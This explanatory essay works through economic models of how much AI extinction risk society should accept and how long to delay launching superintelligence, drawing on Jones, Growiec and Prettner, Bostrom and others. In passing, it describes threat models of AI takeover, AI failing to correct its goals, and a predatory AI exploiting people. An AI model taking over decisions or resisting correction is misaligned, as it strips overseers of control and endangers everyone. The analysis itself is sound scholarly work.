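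This matters most for a singularity, which in economics means growth so fast that consumption becomes infinite in finite time. If utility has no ceiling, infinite consumption has infinite value, and a society should accept any chance of extinction short of certainty to get it. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer γ above 1. Growiec and Prettner report in *The Economics of p(doom)* that most estimates of curvature from people's behaviour are also above 1.

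Those estimates come from ordinary decisions, though, and nobody has observed how much people value a hundredfold rise in consumption. The ceiling could be too low if AI made possible new kinds of goods that people value highly, but assuming there is no ceiling is just as speculative.

### Adding longer lives

Jones's second model is closer to a real decision. The society faces the whole extinction risk once, at the moment it adopts AI. If everyone survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, and the death rate may halve from 1% a year to 0.5%. A constant death rate of 1% implies a life expectancy of 100 years, so halving it means that people live for 200 years on average. The risk cutoff, δ*, is the extinction risk at which adopting AI is exactly as good as never having it:

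δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

With γ = 2, welfare is 7/r − 1/(r + g), measured in years of today's consumption, where g is the growth rate and r is a 1% discount rate plus the death rate. Without AI, both r and g are 2%, so welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. With 10% growth, it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7, so the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity | Singularity, deaths halved |
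|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an interview-based article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones says 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity". That is roughly true when utility has a ceiling but badly wrong near log utility. With γ = 2, where utility has a ceiling, going from 10% growth to a singularity raises the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

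The 7.1% limit is half the 1-in-7 limit that applies when people compare infinite wealth with staying at today's consumption. It is lower because people who refuse AI still get 2% growth, which moves them towards the same ceiling on utility more slowly, so they gain less from the singularity than that comparison suggests.

Longer lives matter far more than growth for anyone with γ = 2 or 3. With γ = 2, an AI that halved the death rate and added nothing to growth would have a cutoff of about 26%, so the extra growth accounts for only three of the 29 percentage points.

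Jones explains this by saying that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". Someone who dies of cancer and someone who dies in an AI catastrophe both lose their remaining years. If the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes is m and from AI is δ, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ + m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two risks. An AI that adds half a percentage point of yearly extinction risk and removes half a point of ordinary mortality therefore leaves each person's odds of survival unchanged. Extra consumption, by contrast, adds less and less utility as consumption grows.

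The welfare formula also describes one person who cares only about their own life and discounts it at 1% a year, so none of this requires concern for future generations.

### Putting more weight on the future

If AI brings only wealth, caring more about the future lowers the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk, since extinction would destroy more. When Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%, the cutoff for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ = 3. As the weight on the future keeps rising, the cutoff goes to zero.

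If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 91% for both curvatures. The death rate is part of the model's discount rate, which is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. The value of the future is a constant yearly utility divided by the discount rate, so it becomes 11 times larger, and a society would accept up to a 10-in-11, or 91%, chance of losing it.

The 91% comes from dividing by a number close to zero. At a net discount rate of 0% instead of −0.45%, the cutoff for γ = 2 is about 52%. The 91% also depends on births continuing at the same rate while fewer people die, which makes the population grow faster forever. Jones anticipates that objection with another example, in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, and society accepts a risk of up to 50%. So the effect is real in his framework, but the 91% depends heavily on permanent population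 growth.

### How far the cutoffs move

Anyone can rework the γ = 2 case with the welfare formula above. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cutoff, growth only | Cutoff, with longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's case | 4.9% | 29% |
| AI brings 4% growth instead of 10% | 2.5% | 28% |
| A year of life is worth 3 years of consumption instead of 6 | 8.7% | 32% |
| A year of life is worth 12 | 2.6% | 27% |
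| The death rate falls by a tenth instead of half | 4.9% | 10% |
| The death rate halves only after 20 years | 4.9% | 23% |
| People value humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own lives | 2.5% | 17% |

The value of a year of life comes from the VSL, with the utility of death set at zero. The choice of zero doesn't affect decisions, because adding the same constant to every outcome leaves their differences unchanged, but the size of the gap between life and death can. When AI brings only growth, doubling that gap roughly halves the acceptable risk. When AI also lengthens lives, the gap hardly matters, because a higher value of life raises the worth of both the years gained and the years at risk. The long dispute over whether a VSL should be $7 million or $14 million therefore has little bearing on decisions that weigh extinction risk against longer lives.

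The simple model is more sensitive to the value of a year of life. If a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption, which is about what Jones's later paper implies, a society with log utility no longer refuses the AI at a 2% yearly risk. It runs the AI for five years and accepts a total risk of nearly 10%.

The 10% growth rate is an assumption too, and Jones notes that reaching it would require the number of researchers, human or artificial, to grow at least five times faster than before. With log utility, assuming 4% growth instead lowers the cutoff from about 36% to 12.5%. He adds that AI is probably most dangerous in the scenarios where it brings enormous growth. An analyst who assumes the growth a superintelligence would bring should therefore also assume the extinction risk it would bring.

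Average growth doesn't help people who don't share in it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a finance paper that AI agents mostly wrote from Chen's outline, gives an example in which total consumption jumps by 50% while the typical household's falls by 25%. On the γ = 2 curve, that household loses utility even if AI is perfectly safe, so it would accept no extinction risk. Even if everyone's consumption grew at the same rate, people with different incomes would accept different levels of risk.

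The last row of the table concerns an assumption that Jones flags himself. His planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies exactly like the certain death of a random 10% of the population, because each person's odds of dying are the same. Many people think extinction is worse. If they value the continuation of humanity as much as the rest of their own lives, the cutoff for growth alone halves, and the cutoff with longer lives falls from 29% to 17%. Most people would still find a 17% risk alarming.

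In both models, society can only accept the AI as it is or reject it. A risk below the cutoff makes AI better than never having it, but a third option may be better still. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a forum post for effective altruists, adds 2% ordinary growth to the simple model whenever the AI is off. In the case this changes most, the best running time for the AI falls from 37 years to 15. If a more limited, controlled AI gave 5% growth without any danger, the growth-only cutoff for the dangerous kind would drop from 4.9% to 1.7%. A 10% risk is well under the 29% cutoff, but taking it now can still be a mistake if a few years of safety work would halve it, which is why Jones says it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling.

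### Why Growiec and Prettner's limits are so strict

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask the same question in *The Economics of p(doom)* and reach a much more cautious answer. In their preferred case, with a curvature of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and AI-driven growth of 30% a year, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. With a curvature of 2 the limit is about 0.001%.

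Their account of where the risk comes from is richer than Jones's. In their framework, explosive growth requires an AI takeover, meaning that AI makes the key decisions in business and government, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Four things then determine the chance of doom: whether AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), whether it takes over (p₂), whether its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and whether an AI that starts out with good goals fails to correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The last failure is a lack of corrigibility. Together:

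p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If each probability is 50%, the chance of doom is 19%. The total is almost the same, 20%, if AI is certain to arrive and has a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of bad goals, and a 50% chance of failing to correct good ones. The economic stakes differ between the two cases because the chance of reaching the good outcome differs. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts for the four probabilities separately, so their examples are only illustrations.

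Their limits are so strict because of the scale of their utility function, not because of this framework. The function sets utility at zero when a person consumes the bare minimum for survival, and their published cutoffs imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times that minimum. For an average American, subsistence would then cost about a dollar a year. The further people's consumption is above the zero-utility level, the more a year of life is worth compared with extra consumption. The table recalculates their cutoffs with Jones's value of a year of life and the same growth and discounting.

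| Curvature | Their cutoff | Value of a year of life it implies, in years of consumption | Cutoff if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | About 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | About 47,000 | 8% |

For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, valuing a year of life at 430 years of consumption means valuing it at about $17 million. The US Department of Health and Human Services uses roughly $600,000 to $1 million. The claim that AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends on a value of life far above any estimate based on what people pay to avoid risk.

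Their scale makes every life above subsistence worth living, whereas Jones's γ = 2 curve implies that many poor people would be better off dead. But their scale no longer matches the VSL, and a single curve of this simple shape can't do both. The cutoffs for γ above 1 have the same problem, which is reason enough not to treat either 0.28% or 16% as a measured limit.

Growiec and Prettner also study later extinction, which Jones leaves out. In their preferred case, society would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. This is nearly the same result as the 0.28% cutoff. At a 3% discount rate, everything after 196 years makes up 0.28% of the total value of the future, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. At a 1% discount rate, the minimum delay rises to 613 years. Readers who find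 it monstrous to accept certain extinction in 196 years are therefore objecting to the discount rate.

The result changes if extinction risk rises as the economy grows, for instance because an AI ignores the side effects of its expansion. If the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption and nobody reduces it, extinction is eventually certain, and faster growth makes it happen sooner. With curvature above 1, the planner would never accept such an AI unless the link between growth and risk were close to zero. If the yearly risk has an upper limit, the most the planner would accept in the preferred case is 0.009% a year.

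Growiec and Prettner's calculations leave out longer lives, the benefit that raised Jones's cutoffs most. They agree that including longer lives would strengthen the case for taking the risk, but they doubt that AI would lower other dangers on balance, since it could also help people design pathogens.

Both papers assume that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, would kill everyone. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, disputes this using the economics of predatory rulers. A ruler who expects to stay in power takes only part of what subjects produce, because taking everything would leave nothing to take next year. Thompson argues that the worst outcome requires three conditions: people can't punish the AI, they can't flee to a rival AI, and the AI cares little about the future. His argument works only if human output is worth more to the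 AI than the energy and land that people use, which might not be true for a very capable AI.

If he is right, extinction is less likely than misalignment, and some of the danger is poverty. On the γ = 2 curve, halving today's consumption lowers utility by one unit out of six, so a 30% chance of that outcome is about as bad as a 5% chance of extinction.

### When standing still is dangerous

In Jones's models, a society that refuses AI is safe from extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that this is false if any dangerous technology already exists, because a world that stops developing still bears the risk from its nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens every year. Technological progress can reduce that risk by supplying solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth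 rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner developed the idea in an earlier paper, *Existential risk and growth*, which suggests that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", when people have technologies that could destroy them but are not yet wealthy enough to spend adequately on protection. In this model, extinction risk first rises with economic development and then falls, as some kinds of pollution have done, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

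The fall depends on the same rise in the value of life that makes Jones's rich society cautious. On the γ = 2 curve, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to someone today and 69 to someone ten times richer. Giving up 1% of consumption for safety also hurts the richer person less. A society that chooses its safety spending well would therefore devote a growing share of its income to safety, and that spending can outweigh the new dangers that technology brings. But according to Growiec and Prettner, humanity in this model can avoid extinction only if the share of output spent on safety rises towards 100% fast enough.

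Faster growth can also reduce extinction risk directly. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), an earlier version of the joint paper, argues that acceleration shortens the time spent at each level of technology. Suppose the dangerous period lasts until the economy is four times larger, and the risk of extinction during it is 0.5% a year. At 2% growth the period lasts 69 years, and the total risk is 29%. At 10% growth it lasts 14 years, and the total risk is under 7%.

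That example assumes that danger comes from time spent at a given level, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. Inventing something new may also be dangerous, which they call transition risk. In a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain how the two interact. Permanent stagnation avoids dangerous experiments, while growth that only brings the same experiments forward leaves their total risk unchanged. If the danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, faster growth increases that risk. In that case there is a safest speed, which is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

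A small calculation with invented numbers shows what determines that speed. Let s be the yearly state risk, and let the yearly risk from experiments be k × g², so that doubling the growth rate quadruples it. Reaching the safe level takes a time proportional to 1/g, so the total risk is proportional to s/g + k × g. It is lowest when:

g = √(s / k)

If state risk is 0.5% a year, and experiments at 10% growth add another 0.5% a year, the safest growth rate is 10%. If state risk is only 0.05% a year, the safest rate is about 3%. The case for faster growth therefore depends on how much danger the world would face if it slowed down.

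The main disagreement about AI is how its own extinction risk compares with the risks it might remove. Growiec and Prettner think misaligned AI is several orders of magnitude more dangerous than those other risks, which would make slow development safest. Someone who thinks engineered pandemics or nuclear war could soon end humanity would want to go faster. AI systems already in use also add to state risk, since people could misuse or lose control of them in any year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) also separates state risk from transition risk, but for a single AI lab deciding how long to hold back.

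State risk also changes Jones's cutoffs. Suppose the world without AI faces an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the rate the *Stern Review* assumed. The growth-only cutoff for γ = 2 stays at about 5% if AI doesn't change this risk, but rises to nearly 10% if AI removes it. Removing a yearly risk of extinction works like lowering the death rate, so a small reduction is worth as much as an enormous increase in wealth.

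Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a planner chooses safety spending for everyone and that a safer period follows the dangerous one. If each new technology creates a new danger that money can't remove, faster growth only brings the next danger sooner. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early work, argued that wealth alone may not make countries careful, because fear of being conquered can drive them to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they become. Getting richer doesn't remove the prisoner's dilemma among AI labs either.

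## Deciding how long to wait for safer AI

Jones's cutoffs show whether a dangerous AI is better than no AI. Governments and developers are more likely to face a choice between launching now and launching later. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but people whom the AI might have saved die during that year, and everyone goes without the extra income.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates the best launch date under many different sets of assumptions. Unless the risk is very high and falls slowly, the best wait is usually a few years at most. In his simplest model, it is about eight months when the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. But this model assumes people die at about three times the actual rate. With the actual rate, the best wait is closer to a decade.

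### When to stop waiting

Suppose a launch either kills everyone or succeeds and makes everyone much safer. Let p(t) be the chance that a launch at time t kills everyone, and m the yearly chance of dying of something else in the meantime. Someone who wants only to live through a successful launch should choose the date that maximises the chance of still being alive multiplied by the chance of success:

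e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

Another year of waiting lowers the chance of being alive by a proportion m. It also raises the chance of success, because p falls. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly gain in the chance of success, as a proportion, exceeds the yearly death rate:

−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) > m

For example, if a year of safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, the chance of success rises from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. Someone with a 1% chance of dying that year should wait, and someone with a 4% chance should not.

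Bostrom credits a 2021 model by Binder with a version of this rule for humanity as a whole, in which m is the yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction. If the AI risk falls at a steady rate r, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches m / (m + r). For example, if the AI risk falls by 10% a year and other extinction risks are 0.1% a year, humanity should wait under this rule until the AI risk is just under 1%, which takes 29 years if it starts at 20%.

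A person who cares only about their own survival and has a 2.5% yearly chance of dying would launch AI once its risk had fallen to 19%. A government that estimated its yearly chance of being destroyed in a war at 1% would wait until the risk was about 9%. People who agree on how dangerous AI is and how fast it is getting safer can therefore still want launch dates decades apart.

### Bostrom's launch dates

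Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If a successful superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the cutoff would be 33%.

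He then lets the launch date vary. People still die after a successful launch, though less often, so the rule changes slightly. The best time to launch is when the risk falls to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch, 1 in 40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1 in 1,400. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the launch threshold is 18.6%. The table gives the waiting times he finds best, with and without a 3% yearly discount on future years of life.

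| Yearly fall in risk | 20% risk now, no discounting | 20% risk now, 3% discounting | 50% risk now, no discounting | 50% risk now, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
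| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Without discounting, the best wait is longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate. If safety improves very quickly, the risk is soon low enough to launch, and if it hardly improves, waiting does little to reduce the risk. A reader who rebuilt the model found one wrong entry in the published table. For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, the table gives a best wait of 14.3 years, but the correct figure is 31.4 years, which the formula confirms.

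Discounting matters most when the risk isn't falling. At 3% a year, an expected 40 years of life have a present value of about 18 years, and an expected 1,400 years have a present value of about 33. A successful launch therefore less than doubles the value of a life, compared with a 35-fold increase without discounting. The highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 44%, so if the risk stays at 50% permanently, the best choice changes from launching now to never launching.

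Bostrom also considers the possibility that life after superintelligence would be better as well as longer. If each year were twice as good, the 44% cutoff would rise to 72%. However, even an infinitely good life afterwards would not justify launching immediately at every level of risk, because waiting also makes a good outcome more likely. In that case, someone who discounts the future at 3% a year should still wait if the risk is above 34% and falling by 10% a year.

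### Risk aversion and the worse off

Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so Bostrom tries a version of his model in which each additional year of life is worth less than the one before. He takes a curvature of 0.26 from studies in health economics. This lengthens the best wait only slightly. If the discount rate is 3%, life after AI is twice as good, and risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 1.1 years when the initial risk is 20%, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years when it is 50%. The risk at launch is still about 18% and 21%, respectively.

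With a curvature of 0.26 and no discounting, someone would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life, and a 93% chance of immediate death to extend it from 40 years to 1,400. The studies measured how people value ordinary lifespans, and no one knows whether the same curve applies to a 1,400-year life.

Bostrom also considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Old and sick people can't wait as long, and poor people have less to lose, so he expects prioritarian weights to favour an earlier launch. He gives no numbers, but his formula shows how far people's interests diverge. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with a 10% yearly chance of dying should want to launch as soon as the risk is below 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so they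 lose almost nothing by waiting another year and should keep waiting as long as the risk is falling.

The view that fairness entitles people to a full life, which they have had by about 70, would reverse Bostrom's conclusion. On this view, the old gain little from superintelligence and the young could lose most of a normal lifespan, so waiting becomes more attractive. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence might remove.

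### The death rate

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year follows from his assumption that people have 40 years left on average and face the same chance of dying every year. But most deaths come late in life, and most people alive today are not old. The 170,000 deaths a day he cites add up to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population. His model also implies that 22% of the people now alive will die within ten years, compared with 6.45% in the projections Shulman and Thornley use for the United States.

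The best launch date depends on how many people die during the wait, not on how long they would live without AI. If the death rate is 0.76% and the risk falls by 10% a year, the launch threshold drops from 18.6% to 6.1%. The best wait is about 11 years if the initial risk is 20%, and about 20 years if it is 50%.

A constant death rate of 0.76% is also wrong, since it would mean that people have 130 years left on average. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. But even if it doubled tomorrow, the best wait at a 20% risk would be nearly five years. The case for waiting only a few months therefore comes largely from a simplification that overstates the death rate in the first years.

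The best wait depends on the size of the medical gain as well. If superintelligence extended remaining life from 40 years to 60, the best wait at a 20% risk would also be about 11 years. At 200 years the best wait falls to two and a half years, so an early launch doesn't require a gain anywhere near 1,400 years.

Jones's model of a one-time risk can be used to study the same question, with γ = 2 and a halved death rate. Houlden's extension of Jones's work, posted on a forum, also lets the risk fall during a pause. The table applies that idea to the one-time risk, with the AI risk falling by 10% a year in every row.

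| Assumptions | Best wait at 10% risk | At 20% risk | At 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's simple model | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| The same, with a 0.76% death rate | 4.7 years | 11 years | 20 years |
| The same as the first row, but AI extends remaining life only to 60 years | 4.2 years | 11 years | 20 years |
| Jones's model, with longer lives | 6.5 years | 13 years | 22 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, with other extinction risks at 0.1% a year | 22 years | 29 years | 38 years |

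At a 5% risk, the median estimate of AI researchers in 2023, launching at once is best under every set of assumptions except the last, where waiting 16 years is best. So a person who thinks the risk is 5% and cares only about people now alive can reasonably oppose a delay. At a 10% risk, the median in the latest survey, the best choice depends on the death rate and the value of longer lives.

All these waits also depend on the assumption that the risk falls by 10% a year, but nobody has measured how fast it falls. Jones's budget calculation has the same problem, because nobody has measured how effective safety spending is.

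### Leaving out future people

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which he calls a person-affecting perspective, and leaves the loss of future generations for later work. This is surprising because his earlier papers helped make the case that the main loss from human extinction would be humanity's future.

Leaving out future people greatly shortens the best wait. The reader who corrected his table also calculated how long to wait if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years. People's expected remaining life drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to about 6%.

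In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He argues that the memorable lines in Bostrom's paper favour speed, while its restriction to existing people lets Bostrom deny that he recommends it. Häggström also objects that the analysis measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores what they want. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for others, but he assumes it roughly cancels out because the old care about the young and the young care about the old, which leaves out people's concern for those not yet born.

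Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He may be right, but he offers no survey evidence. He adds that Bostrom never mentions consent, which raises the separate question of who, if anyone, may impose such a risk.

Bostrom answered similar objections from other critics in the online comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately. He said it would be highly misleading to describe a 97% risk as "acceptable", since the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy for risks up to that level. He also argued that governments behave more as if they served existing citizens than as if they counted every possible future person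 equally.

That last argument doesn't settle much. As one critic in the discussion pointed out, people can care about extinction without counting future people equally, and hardly anyone is indifferent to it. In the calculation with a tenth of life expectancy, a small concern for the future lengthens the best wait from months to a decade. Bostrom's short delays hold for people with no such concern, and he has given little reason to think there are many.

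### Pausing at the right moment

Risk is unlikely to fall steadily. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system with human-level general abilities but before they release it, because researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing about it, and use it to help with the work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years cut the risk roughly in half.

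If such a system existed today and the five-year period brought 5% progress a year, the best pause would be 0.3 years (3.6 months) at a 5% risk, 1.3 years at a 20% or 50% risk, and 6.3 years at an 80% risk. The best launch date tends to be one of these because safety progress slows down at each of them in the schedule he assumed. The scenarios support a pause at a late stage, but they can't establish how long it should be.

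Bostrom also finds that it can be best to reach this stage sooner. In one scenario, the system is five years away by default and the risk is 20%. The best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan assumes that rushing to build the system creates no extra danger and that developers will stop once they have it. He acknowledges that the leading developers are only months apart, which leaves any one of them little room to stop alone.

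Developers would also learn during a pause how dangerous the system is. When Bostrom adds safety tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail, the best launch date depends on the results, coming earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The tests in his model are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes each of them 80% of the time.

Far fewer people would die during a pause if other medical advances lowered the death rate first. If such advances cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause at a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely these advances are. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

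### Adopting AI gradually

Most of these models have a single launch date, but companies adopt AI one use at a time. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled this kind of adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be harmful, and some of the harm is irreversible. Society learns about the danger over time.

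"Regulating Transformative Technologies," by Acemoglu and Lensman, finds that adoption should be gradual and usually start slowly, because using the technology in fewer sectors limits the damage while people learn how risky it is. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly. In Jones's simple model, by contrast, faster growth always makes more risk worth taking. Companies also adopt too quickly when they don't bear all of the harm they cause, so the market won't slow adoption enough on its own.

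Gradual adoption helps most with harms that start small, such as fraud or hospital accidents, and less with extinction. A weak system's good behavior in a few sectors is limited evidence that a much more capable system will behave well, and no one could learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

### What an extra year costs

Häggström was as worried by an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as by Bostrom's paper, because he thought Amodei insisted on pushing ahead with more capable AI. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down enough to gain an extra year or two. The waiting rule can be used to calculate how much safer AI would have to become in an extra year to justify the delay.

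Suppose the extinction risk is 10%. In Bostrom's simple model, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 22%, to 7.8%. With a 0.76% death rate, the required cut is only 6%, to 9.4%. In Jones's model with longer lives, it is about 4.6%. If the risk is 5%, the required cuts are about 47%, 13% and 11%, respectively.

Jones's model also gives the dollar cost of a delay. If AI were perfectly safe, postponing 10% growth by one year would cost the average American about two-thirds of a year's consumption, or $26,000, which is about $9 trillion for the whole country. If AI also halved the death rate, the cost would be nearly three years of consumption, or $118,000 a person and $40 trillion in total. With 4% growth and no change in mortality, it would be about $13,000 a person.

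These costs are far higher than the $294 a person that Jones's $100 billion safety budget would cost. But at these values of life, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth between $137,000 and $183,000 a person, so a year's delay that achieved this would be worth its cost even at the highest of these estimates. The estimates are also probably too high, because they assume that faster growth and medical gains begin on the day of the launch and that nobody benefits from existing AI in the meantime.

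Whether a slowdown adds that much safety depends on how it comes about. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer pause by using up its own lead, because this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. Government moratoriums and international bans could last longer, but he fears they would become permanent or exempt military projects. He also warns that AI could advance explosively after a pause if chips and algorithms keep improving during it, and that work could move to less careful countries. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, want a treaty of unlimited duration.

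A critic in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that many of these describe failed pauses, and that a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. That is a fair point, but a government deciding on a pause can't guarantee that it will succeed, so it has to weigh the chances of success and failure. A badly enforced pause might not reduce the risk, or might even raise it, and people would still die of ordinary causes while it lasted.

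## Testing the result when the probabilities are unreliable

Bostrom's launch dates and Jones's budgets depend on numbers that nobody has measured, so an analyst needs to know whether the conclusions hold if those numbers are badly wrong. The simplest test is a break-even calculation.

### Break-even analysis

Suppose a safety rule costs the United States $100 billion a year and lowers the chance of human extinction. Extinction would kill 340 million Americans, and at $10 million each, their lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion. The rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of extinction by $100 billion / $3.4 quadrillion, or about 1 in 34,000.

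This is easier to judge than a point estimate because people only have to agree on whether the risk, multiplied by the share of it the rule removes, exceeds 1 in 34,000. They can still disagree about either number.

| Yearly extinction risk without the rule | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 29% |
| 0.001% | The rule can't break even |

Someone who puts the annual risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 1% can both support the rule if they think it removes a twentieth of that risk. The result depends much less on the VSL than on the risk. With the Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million, the threshold is 1 in 48,000.

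The $3.4 quadrillion is only an intermediate step in the calculation, since nobody could pay it. Martin and Pindyck (2020) warn in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that a VSL applied to a whole population can easily exceed the value of the country's output over the next 40 years. They cite a study that found a VSL of about $8.4 million but a willingness to pay of only $447,000 to avoid certain death. The break-even figure avoids this problem because the rule costs each American only $294 for a small cut in risk.

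A more serious difficulty is that nobody may be able to tell a yearly risk of 1 in 34,000 from zero. At that risk, a century would pass without a catastrophe 99.7% of the time, and ruling it out from experience alone would take around 100,000 years without one. A forecaster who calls the risk "close to zero" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. The rule might easily pass a cost-benefit test at the first figure and would fail at the second.

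A rule may also miss a small break-even threshold because it might do harm, for example by pushing development towards less careful countries. Suppose a rule has a 51% chance of lowering the yearly risk by some amount and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is only 2% of that amount, so the amount would have to be 1 in 680 for the rule to break even. Break-even analysis works best when people are confident about the direction of the effect and unsure only of its size.

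### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

A single probability of extinction also doesn't show how bad things could get. Climate economists have argued about this for years, mostly in response to Martin Weitzman of Harvard.

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. With a thin tail, such as that of a bell curve, extreme outcomes quickly become so unlikely that an analyst can ignore them. With a fat tail, their probability falls much more slowly. For example, doubling the size of a loss might divide its probability by four, however large the loss is.

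Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that fat tails can break cost-benefit analysis. His "dismal theorem" has four steps:

1. Nobody knows the true distribution of outcomes, so researchers have to infer its spread from limited experience.
2. They must allow for the chance that the spread is wider than it looks. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a fat tail, even if the true distribution is a bell curve. More data makes extreme outcomes less likely but doesn't make the tail thin.
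3. The value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. With γ = 2, someone whose consumption falls to a tenth values the next dollar 100 times as much.
4. In a fat tail, the chance of ruin falls too slowly to offset that rise. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite, and people should sacrifice almost anything now to secure it.

Weitzman avoids an infinite expected loss, and the conclusion that society should spend everything on preventing climate change, by capping the loss with a number similar to a VSL. This number measures how much consumption people would give up to lower the risk of losing civilisation or the natural world. The results depend heavily on its size, which he presumes is very large, and on how far into the tail the analyst looks. He estimated a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming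 above 20°C, but called these estimates unbelievably crude.

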